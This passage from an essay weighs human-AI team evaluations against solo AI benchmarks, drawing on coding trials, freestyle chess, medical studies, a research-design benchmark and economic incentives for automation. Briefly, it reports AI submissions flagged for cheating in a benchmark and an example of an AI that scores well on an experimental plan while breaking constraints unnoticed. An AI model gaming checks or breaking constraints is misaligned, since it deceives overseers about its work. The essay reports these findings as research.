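The 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues involved 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. In nearly all cases, random assignment with even odds then determined whether they could use AI. The jobs took about two hours on average. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time.

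Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, while economics experts had predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts 38%. After finishing the study, the developers still thought AI had cut their time by 20%.

The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and another 4% waiting for it. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, 9% is about 11 minutes. The developers also spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, so the slowdown is not simply the sum of the time spent reviewing, cleaning up and waiting. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five likely causes of the slowdown, including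 the AI's unreliability, the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects and their overoptimism about AI.

The developers' optimism matters because they were free to ignore the AI. A developer who knew when the AI would save time could have used it only then, and been no slower than without it. The trial also shows why users' own reports are a poor substitute for measuring uplift. The trial can't measure synergy, because the AI did not do the same 246 jobs alone.

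Other trials with programmers found large gains. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites experiments with 4,867 developers at three companies, in which those with AI completed about 26% more tasks. Becker and colleagues object to counting tasks, because AI may lead people to split the same work into smaller pieces. They avoided this by having developers define each job before knowing whether they could use AI. But the slowdown may also have been limited to experts working on large projects they knew well. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes in research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used only five, so results are hard to compare.

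METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

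METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

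Most of these problems would make AI look less useful than it was. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

Uplift in speed can also differ from uplift in the value of the work. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about both between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. For example, a researcher might build a dashboard much faster than usual, though it adds little to the project. These figures are people's own estimates, so METR warns that they may be too high, as the developers' estimates were in its first trial.

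### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI both work on every case, but they could instead divide the cases between them. Fügener and colleagues distinguish two ways people and AI can complement each other. If they are good at different cases, it makes sense to give each case to whichever does it better. If the person can tell whether the AI's answer to a case is right, it makes sense to have the AI advise the person.

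They tested the idea by simulating different arrangements using the answers from the image experiment. In the best arrangement, the AI alone handled the 64 images it was most certain about. One person with AI advice handled each of the next 16. That left enough people for several to look at each of the 20 hardest images without AI.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each arrangement added, compared with one person working alone on every image. The last two columns show variations in which the AI was weaker or stronger than the people.

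| Arrangement | Main result | Weaker AI | Stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone on every image | +8.9 | −8.2 | +25.9 |
| Person with AI advice on every image | +11.7 | +1.9 | +21.5 |
| Best mix | +19.5 | +6.8 | +25.6 |

In the main result, having the AI advise on every image produced a small positive synergy of 2.8 points (11.7 − 8.9), but dividing the images between people and the AI produced a much larger gain. Almost all of the mix's advantage came from giving images to the AI and moving people to the hard ones, while the advice had a slightly negative effect. The stronger AI did better alone than when it advised people, and the mix did no better than that AI alone.

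These are simulations based on answers that people gave in 2019 with the help of an even older AI, and they ignore the cost of organising the work. They also depend on the AI being less certain when it is more likely to be wrong. Still, Agarwal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with radiologists. They calculated that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, given both accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. If radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own information, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI, so better training could change this conclusion.

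Having the AI refer cases to a person, instead of the person consulting the AI, can also work. In image classification experiments described in ZEW's *How Should Humans Collaborate with Machines?*, people did much better with an AI's advice but could not beat the AI alone. The team beat it only when the AI classified the images and handed the ones it had low confidence in to a person.

Another option is to have the person and the AI answer separately, then combine their answers. One study combined more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors and AI models made of over 2,100 written medical cases. The combined diagnoses were more accurate than those from either group alone, according to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. People and AI tended to make different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. The best results came from combining several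 people with several models, so a clinic with one doctor and one AI should expect a smaller gain.

*AutoAnalysis* also found higher uplift and synergy in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons. The 2024 review included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to draw a firm conclusion.

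### What weak synergy means for the charge against benchmarks

These results partly support critics of solo benchmarks. A team's success depends on things that a solo score doesn't measure, such as whether people can recognise the AI's mistakes, how long checking takes and who handles which cases. In the image simulations, a better arrangement could add more accuracy than advice did, without any improvement in the AI. A developer that worked on these problems could make its existing models much more useful to people. But the experiments don't show that benchmarks are why these problems remain, and employers and researchers also have to solve them.

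The results also pose a problem for the critics, because the AI is sometimes more accurate without people. A team evaluation that reported only uplift would hide those cases, while reporting synergy as well would sometimes support automation.

Accuracy is often not all that matters, however. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person may be worth including just to prevent rare but very harmful errors. Suppose the AI in the opening example makes 20 errors in 100 cases, four of them severe, while the team makes 24, one of them severe. If a severe error does ten times as much harm as a minor one, the AI's errors do 56 units of harm and the team's do 33. A hospital would be right to prefer the team, even though its synergy on accuracy is −4.

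## Does the person's contribution last as AI improves?

If an experiment finds that a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, the finding holds only for the AI tested. A later model may make fewer mistakes and leave the person less to correct. If people eventually add nothing to a task, the AI's score when working alone becomes the right measure for that task.

The previous section's model of advice shows how the person's job gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases with a weaker and a stronger AI.

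| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the person is right | 140 | 14 |
| Only the AI is right | 240 | 294 |

With the weaker AI, a person who makes all 140 possible corrections can wrongly overrule it in more than half of the 240 other cases and still raise the score. With the stronger AI, if the same person wrongly overrules it in more than 14 of 294 cases, or about 5%, the team does worse than the AI alone. A person whose skill hasn't changed therefore has to be far more selective about when to disagree.

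### Freestyle chess

Chess has the longest record of people working with machines that can beat them. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue computer in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both players could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier without computers, but this match ended 3–3. He concluded that the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

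In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. Two versions of Hydra, a specialised chess computer, entered with 16 and 32 processors, and both went out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the event using three ordinary computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they beat a grandmaster's team in the final by 2.5 points to 1.5. Some of their opponents had ratings 1,000 points higher, a gap that would normally leave the weaker player almost no chance.

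Kasparov attributed the amateurs' win to their skill at getting their computers to look deeply into positions. He argued that weak players who used computers with a good process could beat a strong computer alone, and could also beat strong players who used computers with a worse process. A four-game final is little evidence for such a general rule, and nobody tested the same players with different processes.

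*Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players' results in ordinary chess tournaments and in tournaments played with engines (chess programs). The skills that made someone good at working with an engine were unrelated, or even negatively related, to skill in ordinary chess.

The evidence is less clear on how much the people added to the engines. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a University at Buffalo researcher used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008 with 849 performances by computers playing alone in those years. Freestyle entrants had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move. They did slightly worse than the computers when the study ranked performances by the average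 size of their mistakes, possibly because many of the computers had more time per move. Some freestyle entrants were also machines without people.

One such machine, with 32 processors, came first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished sixth in the final. Vasik Rajlich, a chess programmer, won the tournament playing with his wife Iweta, an international master (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007).

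Ten years later, an engine playing alone won a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best team that included a person came third. *The future is here* (Silver, 2017) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone and, within a day, could beat the strongest existing programs. So in games lasting a few hours, the period when people clearly helped the best engines probably lasted little more than a decade.

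### Why good human moves became hard to use

A person can still know something useful after the machine has become much stronger, but the team has to recognise when to use it. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) studied this with simulated chess teams in *Modeling the Centaur*. Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, stood in for the person and played at the level of a strong amateur. Its partner was Leela, an engine that learned only by playing against itself. When they suggested different moves, a "manager" program chose between them. Each team played 1,000 games against another engine.

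The table shows the results when Maia and Leela were about equally strong. A win counts as one point and a draw as half.

| Who chose the moves | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team managed by a strong chess engine (best version) | 50% |
| Team managed by a program trained on the team's results | 54% |
| Team managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

The strongest engine used as a manager would have scored 94% playing the games itself, but no engine-managed team scored much above 50%. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that such an engine evaluates each move as if it would play the rest of the game, even though its weaker teammates will. The trained manager did better because it had learned which teammate to rely on in each kind of position.

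Shoresh and Loewenstein then replaced Leela with three increasingly strong versions and strengthened the opponent to match. Both the engine and the trained manager still produced a team that beat Leela alone with the first version, but neither did with the two strongest. The oracle still gained a considerable advantage by using Maia's moves sparingly, so Maia was suggesting some moves that were better than Leela's.

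No real team could use the oracle, because it tests each suggestion by simulating the opponent's replies. Maia is also a limited substitute for a person, because it plays without looking ahead. Still, the experiment suggests that a person can stop contributing while they still have something to contribute, because the few decisions where the weaker partner is right become too hard to pick out.

### Correspondence chess

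Correspondence players have days to think about each move and may use engines, so people should remain useful for longer than in faster games as engines improve. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how he used to beat opponents who had engines. In one game, the engines of the time favoured castling, which kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame that was certain to be drawn. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame, which was too far ahead for those engines to calculate.

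Edwards believes neural-network engines have removed most such chances. He won the 32nd world championship with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error, whereas the winner of the fifth championship had 12 more wins than losses. In one game of his final, Edwards tried to force a weakness through dozens of moves of slow manoeuvring, but he had to abandon the plan because it would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, after which the rules allow a draw. He thinks long plans like this may be the main hope left for human players.

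*Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence chess tournaments now end in draws. The draws could mean that people add nothing to their engines' play, or that both players add enough to avoid losing. A player can always copy the engine's move, so a draw shows only that the person didn't seriously weaken the engine's play.

So many draws would hide even a real contribution. Suppose a person's help allowed a team to win 60% of the games that weren't drawn. In 1,000 games with 980 draws, the team would win 12 and lose 8, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time. Correspondence tournaments also don't compare the same engine playing with and without a person, which would settle the matter.

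A better test would give both sides the same engine, computer and thinking time, and add a person to one side. Organisers could reduce draws by starting games from risky, unbalanced positions, as the main engine championship does according to The Spectator Australia, and having each side play both colours. Nickel describes a different remedy, a scoring system that gives more credit to a player who finishes a drawn game with more material. A 13-player tournament began testing it in November 2025. This system would produce more varied scores, but it would also change what players try to achieve.

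### Medical decisions

A chess player and an engine see the same board, but a doctor may know something about the patient that the AI doesn't. That advantage won't necessarily shrink as the AI gets better at using the information it has. In the radiology experiment in the previous section, the patient's history improved radiologists' accuracy on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

*Effective Generative AI* (Saghafian and Idan, 2024) describes work with the Mayo Clinic on transplant patients' risk of readmission to hospital. Even the best expert did much worse than an ordinary algorithm, but an algorithm that used experts' intuition did better than both. People can therefore have useful information about a task even when AI is much better at it.

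Saghafian and Idan call the winning system a "centaur", by which they mean a single model that has learned from human judgments, not a doctor and an AI discussing a patient. The experts contribute while developers are building the model, so their knowledge would last, but they may have no part in later decisions. A solo benchmark would be a good test of such a model. The work also concerned predicting risk, a narrower task than diagnosis.

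In the previous section's study of written cases, combining doctors' diagnoses with those of AI models had an advantage. That advantage will shrink if newer models stop making the mistakes that doctors catch. But a written case leaves out part of the doctor's work, because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record. AI could overtake doctors on written cases and still depend on them to gather those facts. To measure that contribution, a trial would have to start with the patient and compare the doctor, the AI and the two together.

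### Designing experiments

Research might seem safer for people because nobody knows the answer in advance. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the part of research that involves deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. Its benchmark has eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model.

The model or person being tested described each experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so programming skill made little difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the baseline.

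The researchers measured how much computing a model needed to match an expert's result. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), while GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

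The quality of the models' final results has improved more steadily, doubling about every 14.6 months with no sign of recent acceleration. Models have therefore overtaken people much faster in efficiency than in quality.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the records that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. An expert might therefore improve a model's work, but this advantage could be short-lived, because a developer could train the model to make these checks or add them to its instructions.

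The experts had no advantage in originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, most of which combined known methods, as the better AI submissions did.

TasteVal cannot show whether an expert and a model would do better together, because the experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. Adding a condition that allowed this would be straightforward, but cost would complicate the comparison. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, and one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. For a laboratory with a fixed budget, an expert working with the model, at the same cost as an expert alone, would have to beat the best of about 32 attempts by the model rather than a single attempt.

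The benchmark also gave the models a clear measure of progress, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and described the aim only in general terms. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The experts didn't attempt this version, so the result doesn't show that people cope better with a vague aim.

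### Setting goals, checking results and taking responsibility

People who no longer do a task can still decide what the task should be, check the result and take responsibility for the consequences. In TasteVal, people spent about 30 hours per task choosing the problem, deciding how to score the answers and writing the rules before any model started. Afterwards, they checked every submission that an automatic auditor had flagged for cheating.

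A score on a fixed task can't measure how well a person sets goals, because the test's designers have already set the goal. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that they did not measure the ability to pick problems worth solving. An evaluation could measure it by giving people, AI systems and teams the same budget, letting each choose its own projects, and asking judges to rate the results without knowing who chose the projects. The judges might have to wait years to learn which projects were worthwhile.

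A benchmark can measure what a person contributes by checking an AI's work if the test includes mistakes to find. Evaluators can plant errors in the work and record how many the person catches, how often the person rejects correct work, and how long the checking takes. If they rely on natural errors, they will need many cases, since an AI that is right 98% of the time makes only 20 mistakes in 1,000.

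Machines can take over some of the checking too. In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can confirm that each step of a formally written proof follows from the ones before. When an AI writes such a proof, a person no longer has to check the argument, but still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians were asking, because a correct proof of the wrong statement would also pass.

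**Carrying responsibility.** A correct answer earns the same score whether or not anyone is willing to take responsibility for it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Puzzles to Paradigms*, a survey of people and AI agents working together in science, that a system can succeed at a task while human accountability fails. In one of their examples, an AI scores well on an experimental plan even though it broke some of the constraints while producing it, and nobody notices because the test examines only the plan.

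Evaluators can at least test whether a person is in a position to be responsible for the work, by recording whether the person saw the important steps, had time to judge them and had the power to stop the work. Someone without these can be blamed for a mistake they could not have prevented. Responsibility may outlast the person's other roles, since a law or an employer can assign it regardless of whether the person or the AI is more accurate. But it may not provide many jobs if one manager can sign off the work of a hundred agents.

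### How long the stage lasts

The chess record supports the view that team evaluations measure a passing stage. People helped the best engines for some years, then the engines improved until nobody could easily show that a person added anything. TasteVal suggests that this stage could be much shorter in other fields, because a model that is half as efficient as an expert could match the expert in three months if the recent trend continued. A team evaluation might take longer than that to design and run. An evaluation made of tasks that AI can't yet do alone would go out of date soonest.

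On this view, developers who focus on how well AI performs alone are only preparing for what will happen anyway. But chess is an unusually favourable case for this view, because the goal never changes, the result is never in dispute, and nobody has to answer for a lost game as a surgeon does for an operation.

The opposing view is that the length of the stage depends partly on what developers optimise for. Chess programmers mostly tried to win games. Kasparov complained in 2010 that they had given up on programs that think like people, because ones that searched through millions of moves already played the best chess and sold well. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) found that existing engines were poor at predicting people's moves. Maia, which they trained on human games, was much better. They also built a model that predicts when a person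 is about to make a serious mistake.

A partner with these abilities could warn a player at the right moment or suggest plans the player could follow. Shoresh and Loewenstein's oracle shows that strong engines missed some useful human-like moves, and their trained manager shows that developers can build systems to look for them. But that manager stopped helping when the engine became much stronger than its partner. Better AI partners might have kept human chess players useful for longer, but no experiment shows that they would have, or for how long.

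Supporters of team evaluations can also argue that people's contribution shifts to tasks that nobody has tested yet, such as choosing which problems to work on. This is often true, but it is too easy to say each time a test shows that people no longer add anything. Until recently, few benchmarks covered experiment design either. The argument would be more convincing if supporters named the remaining human tasks in advance and measured them, so that results from later models could prove them wrong.

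Chess also shows that people can benefit from an engine even after they can no longer improve its play. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster stood until 1991, and by 2010 players had broken it twenty more times. Kasparov attributes much of this to game databases and to engines that give children a strong opponent at home. Neither an engine's solo score nor a freestyle team's result would measure that benefit. An evaluator would have to test how well people play without the engine after training with it.

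## How much of the push comes from the market rather than from benchmarks

The strongest chess engines also sold well, and AI developers may likewise have two reasons to build systems that work alone. A model that can do a junior accountant's work alone gets a high score on a solo benchmark, and an accounting firm may buy it because it costs less than the accountant. If developers mainly care about the revenue, they would aim to build such models even without the benchmarks, and changing the benchmarks would have little effect.

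To add customers to Haupt and colleagues' model of a developer's choices, let m be what customers pay for an improvement on each item. The developer's effort then becomes a∗ = C⁻¹A′(v + m), where v is still the benchmark's weights. Take the earlier case in which solo training and training with people compete (0.5), with no spillover. Suppose customers pay 0.8 for solo success and 0.4 for help to a person, and a benchmark adds 0.2 to one of them.

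| What the benchmark scores | Change in solo success | Change in help |
|---|---|---|
| No benchmark | +0.80 | 0 |
| Solo success | +1.07 | −0.13 |
| Help | +0.67 | +0.27 |

In this made-up example, customers account for about three quarters of the gain in solo success (0.80 of 1.07). The choice of benchmark still determines whether help gets better or worse, so even a weak influence from benchmarks can matter when customers give the developer little reason to choose either way.

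Customer demand and benchmarks also influence each other. A firm that can't test many models itself may choose one from a leaderboard, so a benchmark can change what customers pay for, and benchmark makers may choose subjects that customers already care about. Developers' products would therefore resemble the benchmarks whether demand or the benchmarks influenced developers more.

### Why buyers and sellers might favour automation

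*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, by the MIT economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), gives the most detailed account of the market's role. It defines a technology as pro-worker if it makes people's skills more valuable by expanding what they can do. This is a stricter standard than augmentation, because a tool can speed up a job and still make the worker's expertise less valuable.

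Pro-worker tools ought to appeal to employers, since they let the same staff produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues also expect AI to be better at collaboration than at automation in most expert work. A system that replaces an expert has to be right almost all the time, while a tool that an expert uses can help even if it is far from perfect. Yet they believe much of the investment in workplace AI goes toward automation. They base this on anecdotal evidence and acknowledge that there are no authoritative estimates of how effort is split between the two.

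Acemoglu and colleagues consider some innocent explanations for why companies don't invest more in pro-worker tools. The tools may be harder to build than the researchers think, or less profitable. Companies may also expect AI to surpass people at everything within a few years, which would make such tools a poor investment. The researchers doubt that AI is close to this, but the expectation could discourage investment even if it is wrong.

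They find it more convincing that buyers and sellers have the wrong incentives. Managers in conflict with a union may buy machines to reduce their dependence on its members, and would be wary of a tool that made those members more important. Managers of non-union workers can have a similar motive if those workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

Suppose a firm pays its workers $50 million a year, although they could earn only $40 million in other jobs, and a machine could do the same work for $45 million. If the firm automates, its owners gain $5 million and the workers lose $10 million, so the two groups together are worse off. The owners would automate even without a benchmark. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do target automation at tasks where workers earn more than they could elsewhere.

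Developers have reason to build what such buyers want. The leading ones have also become good at selling automation software to companies, and start-ups that build on their platforms or sell to them face the same pressure. At an MIT panel, Acemoglu said that tech companies' business models were "not really aligned" with helping workers, according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*. The panel also cited a technical obstacle, which is that general-purpose models often lack the job-specific knowledge needed to assist an electrician or a teacher.

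Competition should correct some of these problems. If developers have misjudged what customers want, a rival with better assisting tools should eventually take their business, as Acemoglu and colleagues accept. The conflict over pay is harder to correct, because the owners in the example know exactly what they are buying.

The economists' last explanation, separate from the market and benchmarks, is that the AI field treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed all human capabilities, as its highest goal. They argue that this ideal shapes what companies, researchers and funders work on. Acemoglu told the MIT panel that it was "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

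The economists' section on causes doesn't mention benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that benchmarks are unimportant, because they did not set out to test the effect of benchmarks. A solo benchmark with a human baseline could also be one way the ideal of AGI influences engineers' daily work. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Acemoglu and colleagues write that these failures "may lead to" underinvestment in pro-worker AI. This wording fits the evidence better than the Brookings version, where they write that the failures do lead to it.

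### Taxes and prices

Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that US taxes fall much more heavily on labour than on the equipment and software that can replace it. Suppose a job costs $100 with a worker and $110 with software before tax. If taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software, the firm pays $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the software. It automates, even though the worker was the cheaper way to get the job done. (These rates are invented to show the mechanism.)

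Software that assists workers gets the same favourable tax treatment as software that replaces them, but a firm saves on labour taxes only by using less labour. A tool that helps the same staff do better work in the same hours saves none of that tax. The argument also fits some kinds of AI better than others. Generous equipment write-offs help a company that buys its own computers more than one that pays a monthly fee for a chatbot, although both pay payroll taxes on wages.

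Prices can also hold automation back. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in the US, mostly in limited settings, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A test of robots' abilities would therefore be little help in predicting what employers will buy.

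Price seems to matter less with language models. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) found in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that the tasks businesses most often gave to Claude tended to cost more than the rarer ones. They concluded that businesses respond more to what the model can do, and to the value of automating a task, than to the price. If so, benchmarks and the market can reinforce each other, because developers under pressure from benchmarks make models more capable of working alone, and customers who were waiting for that capability then use it to automate.

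### What developers say, and what they sell

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI released its benchmark GDPval seven years later, which supports the view that benchmarks record what developers already want. But by 2018 researchers had been testing machines against people for decades, and the definition itself reads like a benchmark in which an AI works alone and is compared with humans.

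Developers also say they want to help workers, as OpenAI did when it presented GDPval. Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, said in September 2026 that his team was exploring whether the company could steer its technology toward augmenting workers. "I don't actually know if it's possible or not," he said, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026). He described this as part of weighing the public costs of Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests, which suggests he expects the two to conflict at least sometimes.

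Some start-ups state their aims more directly. Mechanize announced in 2025 that it would build training environments and benchmarks to enable the full automation of the economy. Its goal of automation clearly led to the benchmarks, rather than the reverse. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab the same year. At its launch, the company said it wanted to build systems that collaborate with people instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones.

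A product's purpose can also depend more on the employer than on the technology. Acemoglu and colleagues describe Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. It gives cleaners advice, such as how to remove a grease stain, and uses computer vision to check the finished work. The economists guess that it differs little technically from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, but they regard only the cleaners' assistant as potentially pro-worker, because its makers designed it to support workers' autonomy. They say they can't predict which design employers will find more profitable.

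Companies' use of AI is better evidence than their announcements. Anthropic develops AI and uses its own product heavily. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. The company had also been hiring for a smaller share of junior technical positions. But employees' attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, and staff had started building tools to keep track of it.

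A company in that position has a commercial reason to want AI whose work is easy to check, a quality that solo benchmarks rarely reward. The market may therefore push toward better collaboration once agents are common, even if it first pushed toward automation.

Evidence from other businesses is similarly mixed. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Reduced hiring fits the view that customers want to save labour, but the value of reorganising suggests that simply replacing a worker with AI is often not the most profitable choice, though it may be the easiest. Anthropic sells Claude and spoke only to companies that use it, so the interviews may overstate how useful AI is to businesses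 in general.

### What people do with Claude

The Anthropic Economic Index tracks how people use Claude. An AI model sorts a sample of anonymised conversations into five types, which Anthropic groups as automation or augmentation.

| Type | What the user does | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little further discussion | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task and gives feedback as needed | Automation |
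| Task iteration | Works through a task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for information or an explanation | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks for feedback on their own work | Augmentation |

Anthropic originally reported 57% augmentation and 43% automation for the first edition of its index, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). The table uses the slightly different figures that Anthropic (2026) gave in its January report. All these figures are for Claude's chat product.

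| Date of conversations | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% |

Augmentation then rose slightly to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The latest edition, from June 2026, does not give a new overall split.

In August 2025, users seemed to be rapidly learning to hand over whole tasks, but much of that change had reversed by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory that lasts between conversations, encouraged people to collaborate more, though it still sees a slow underlying trend toward automation. The measurement is too rough to settle the matter. When Appel and colleagues used an older version of Claude to classify the August conversations, they got an automation share of 45% instead of 49%, a difference as large as the fall between August and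 November.

Businesses often use Claude through its programming interface (API), which lets their own software send it requests. Appel and colleagues classified 77% of this use as automation in August 2025, compared with about half of chat use. This is the index's best evidence that customers want automation, but it is weaker than it seems because the API is designed for software to use, and a company that wants its staff to work with Claude can give them the chat product instead.

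In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation's share of API use had fallen sharply by February. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how Anthropic's index classifies workflows, not a change in what businesses want. Claude Code splits a job into many small API requests, and the index labels these as separate tasks. API requests are still far more likely than chats to involve handing over a task outright.

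### Why use does not reveal intent or effect

The index describes conversations, which may have nothing to do with anyone's job. In February 2026, 42% of chats were personal and another 12% were coursework. Asking Claude to translate a cousin's letter counts toward automation, although no translator has lost any work. Editing an article with Claude over many rounds counts toward augmentation, even if the publisher used to pay a second editor to help.

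How people work with AI also depends on the product. Anthropic (2026) found in its June edition that people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in its chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same kinds of task. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, but one human prompt in Claude Code. The difference in autonomy remained when the products used the same class of model. A developer can therefore use product design to shift people toward delegation or collaboration, without retraining the model or improving any benchmark score.

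Delegation also does not necessarily show what users would like in the long run. Anthropic once thought that experienced users might automate more, but people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work through tasks with Claude, and their conversations succeeded more often. They may have learned that working with Claude gets better results. Or early users may differ from later ones, and those who got little from Claude may have left.

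In the survey Anthropic published in June, over half of respondents hoped for some form of augmentation in ten years, such as working with AI on something meaningful or having a career that still mattered. Just over half hoped that AI would automate the tedious parts of their jobs. These hopes are compatible, so a developer that asked users what they wanted would get no clear instruction to build only one kind of AI. The respondents were also users, who often don't decide what their employers buy.

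### Observations that would separate the causes

Automation transformed spinning and weaving in the early Industrial Revolution, long before AI benchmarks existed. In US manufacturing, labour's share of value added fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016, a decline that Acemoglu and colleagues associate with automation. Markets can produce a great deal of automation without benchmarks, so critics need to show that benchmarks add to it.

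The section on developers described an experiment that would assign leaderboards at random. Without that experiment, researchers could look for cases where the market and benchmarks would lead developers to make different choices.

| Situation | If the market is the main cause | If benchmarks add a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of work are equally valuable and equally suited to AI, but only one has benchmarks | Developers try equally hard to automate both | Developers try harder where there are benchmarks |
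| A new solo benchmark appears, but customers' spending stays the same | Little changes | Developers buy more training tasks of that kind |
| Labour becomes more expensive in one industry, but its benchmarks stay the same | Developers try harder to automate that industry | Little changes |
| Researchers build AI systems but have no customers | They have no special reason to prefer solo systems | They mostly build solo systems |

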